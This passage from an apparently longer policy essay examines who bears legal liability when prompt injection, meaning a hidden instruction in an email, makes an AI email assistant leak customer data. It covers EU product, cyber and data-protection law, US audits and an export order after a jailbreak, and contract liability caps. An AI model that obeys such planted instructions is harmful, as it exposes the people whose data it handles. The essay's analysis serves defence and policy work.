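The law puts the main burden on the maker of the finished product. Under Article 13(5), as quoted by SpringLex (2024), manufacturers must "exercise due diligence" when they use other companies' components, so that those components do not compromise the product's security. A company that sells an email assistant would have to vet the calendar tool, gateway and filter it built into the product.

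It is less certain whether a hosted model counts as a component. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ*, a summary by a vendor of compliance services, distinguishes between components that form part of a product and outside systems that the product depends on. An open-weight model shipped with the assistant looks like a component, but one that the assistant reaches over the internet may be an outside dependency, which Article 13(5) doesn't cover. The manufacturer would still have to consider the model's risks and design its own product to reduce them, for example by limiting what the assistant can send.

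Like David C's advice to assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, the law leaves the product's maker to limit the damage. It requires little of the model developer, which is further removed from the product but could make the attacks rarer.

Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, including those that affect a product's ability to keep sensitive data confidential. According to the Act's text on EUR-Lex, they have 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notice, and another month to send a final report. They must also tell affected users about the incident and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. Manufacturers have a similar duty to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting.

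This should help customers find out about real attacks sooner. It would not necessarily have helped with EchoLeak, because the deadline starts only when someone is known to be exploiting the flaw.

A guardrail sold as software is a product under this law, so a specialist security firm has the same duties as the maker of an agent. A high-risk AI system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's formal declaration covers them.

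### Defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets out who must compensate an injured person, and the person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. It treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (EUR-Lex, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024).

For prompt injection, the most important part of the Directive is its short list of harms. A person can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and for destroyed or corrupted private data, but not for leaked data. If an attacker got an assistant to delete somebody's family photographs, the owner could claim under the Directive, but would have to use another law if the attacker only copied them. Companies can't claim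 under the Directive for their own losses.

For the harms it covers, the Directive spreads liability in a way Calabresi might have found sensible. The maker of the product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that caused the problem. The injured person can recover the full amount from either, and the two makers can then dispute their shares. The attacker's part in the harm does not reduce what the makers owe.

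A model developer would have two obvious defences. The first is that a component maker isn't liable if the fault lies in the design of the finished product. The developer could say that the company should never have let the assistant delete files, and would sometimes be right. The second is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge. This defence looks weak for prompt injection, which is well known in the field. Nobody can cure prompt injection, but the defence covers defects that nobody could discover, so it doesn't obviously help the developer.

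The injured person would still have to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Developers might reply that no language model resists every planted instruction and that they had warned their customers. Courts will have to decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect from a technology with a known and possibly permanent weakness.

Specialist firms may face more legal risk than they realise. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take into account any failure to do so. The court also considers how the seller presented the product, so a judge may hold a guardrail to a higher standard if the firm advertised it as able to "stop" prompt injection.

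The rules on evidence are closer to the American side of Anderson's comparison. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant records. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company may then try to prove otherwise. This matters for agents because few of the business leaders in the Arkose Labs survey felt very confident that they could prove what an agent had done.

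### Ten leaked messages

Suppose the two-hundred-person company is European and has built its assistant on a model hosted by an American developer. A stranger's email contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant sends him ten messages containing customers' personal data.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies most directly, whether or not AI is involved. The company decides why and how to use its customers' data, so it is the "controller" and must protect the data appropriately. After the leak, it normally has 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority, and it must tell the customers if the risk to them is high. Customers can claim compensation, including for distress.

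The American developer would usually be a "processor", a company that handles data on the controller's behalf. Processors have their own duty to keep the data secure, and customers can sue them for breaking it. But the developer may argue that its systems worked as described and that the company gave the assistant permission to write to strangers. The company could escape liability by proving that it was in no way responsible, but this would be hard because it gave that permission.

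| Law | Does it cover this leak? | Who owes a duty | To whom | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | The company, and the developer for its own processing | Customers and the data-protection authority | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No, unless the assistant is high-risk | The company, as the system's provider | Regulators | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Only if the weakness amounts to a systemic risk | The developer | The AI Office | August 2025 |
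| Cyber Resilience Act | If the company sells the assistant to others | The company, as manufacturer | Authorities and users | September 2026 for reports, December 2027 for the rest |
| Product Liability Directive | Not for the leak alone | The company, and possibly the developer | Injured individuals | Products from 9 December 2026 |

The company has by far the most duties. Its customers will seek compensation from it first, and it will then have to recover what it can from the developer, mainly under their contract. This is partly fair, because the company connected the mailbox and could have left out the sending tool. But the result is close to the "customer only" row in the earlier example, where the developer has little legal reason to spend the €100.

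The developer does have other reasons to secure its system, such as protecting its reputation and keeping its customers. Gray Swan's test results suggest that some developers respond to these reasons much more than others.

### American audits and promises

The most forceful American action of 2026 was an export-control order. In June, as Riegler and colleagues describe, the government suspended foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone to comply. Anthropic says the trigger was a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its own researchers had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong".

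This check was largely independent, because the government chose the testers and could say no. It was also blunt. A European company that had built its assistant on Fable 5 would have been without a model for more than two weeks. And the tests were about whether people could misuse the models for hacking, so the company would have learned little from them about whether a stranger's email could take control of its assistant.

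Some states have turned to outside audits, including Illinois, where SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. Pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that the value of such a rule depends heavily on who selects and pays the auditor.

In California, a 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify that AI developers took enough care to prevent injuries and property damage. Certified developers would have gained some protection in court. That could reward careful developers, but if several bodies competed for developers' fees, the most lenient one might attract the most business, and its certificate would still weaken an injured person's case. A 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Enrolment helps a state act against dishonest auditors, but by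 itself it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is weaker than any of these because it is voluntary. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that President Trump had signed it with the heads of six technology companies. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are sensible measures, and companies may find it awkward to drop them after a public promise. But no court can enforce the accord, so an auditor who reports problems can rely only on the company's goodwill and public opinion.

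Safety audits can also miss the security an email assistant needs. An auditor might confirm that a model refuses to help build weapons and that the developer guards its weights well, without testing whether the model obeys commands hidden in email. An audit of the developer also wouldn't examine the permissions a deployer has set. A legislature that wanted to protect the customers in the ten leaked messages would have to require both a test for hidden commands and a review of the deployer's permissions.

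### What contracts leave to the customer

Business software contracts usually require the supplier to protect its own systems. But they also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, and cap the supplier's liability for other losses, often at about a year's fees. Suppose the European company pays its model developer €20,000 a year and the leak costs it €300,000 in legal advice, compensation and lost clients. With a cap of one year's fees, the company could recover at most €20,000, even if the developer were entirely to blame.

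Security firms limit their liability too. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped its liability in the "single-digit millions". In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, which can sometimes override a cap. A company that hires a specialist to guard its assistant may therefore get useful protection against attacks but still bear most of the losses from any that succeed.

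Liability caps have a reasonable purpose. A developer that charges a fraction of a cent to summarise an email doesn't know whether the email contains a lunch invitation or the plans for a merger. If the developer had to cover every customer's worst loss, it would have to raise prices for all of them, including companies with nothing valuable to steal. The customer knows what its data is worth and can keep the most sensitive files away from the assistant.

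But the argument applies better to the size of a loss than to its cause. The customer can't see or improve the model's training, and a very low liability cap leaves the developer with little financial reason to improve it. Developers have accepted more liability when customers demanded it. Since 2023, several have promised to defend business customers who face copyright claims over a model's output. A similar promise for prompt injection would be far riskier, because developers can't predict how often attackers will succeed or what each agent will be able to access.

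Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a company can't use a contract to exclude or reduce what it owes an injured person, but companies have more freedom to divide the cost among themselves. When a small firm supplies software for another company's product, the product's maker can agree in advance not to recover the cost from that firm if the software is defective. This could help a security start-up sell a filter to a much larger company without risking bankruptcy, but the larger company would then have to pay for the filter's failures.

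The AI Act's written agreements cover information and access, but not payment. The AI Office may publish free model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and the suppliers of their tools and services. These would most help small companies, which tend to receive a large supplier's standard terms and have little power to change them. However, the model terms are voluntary, so a supplier can keep its own contract.
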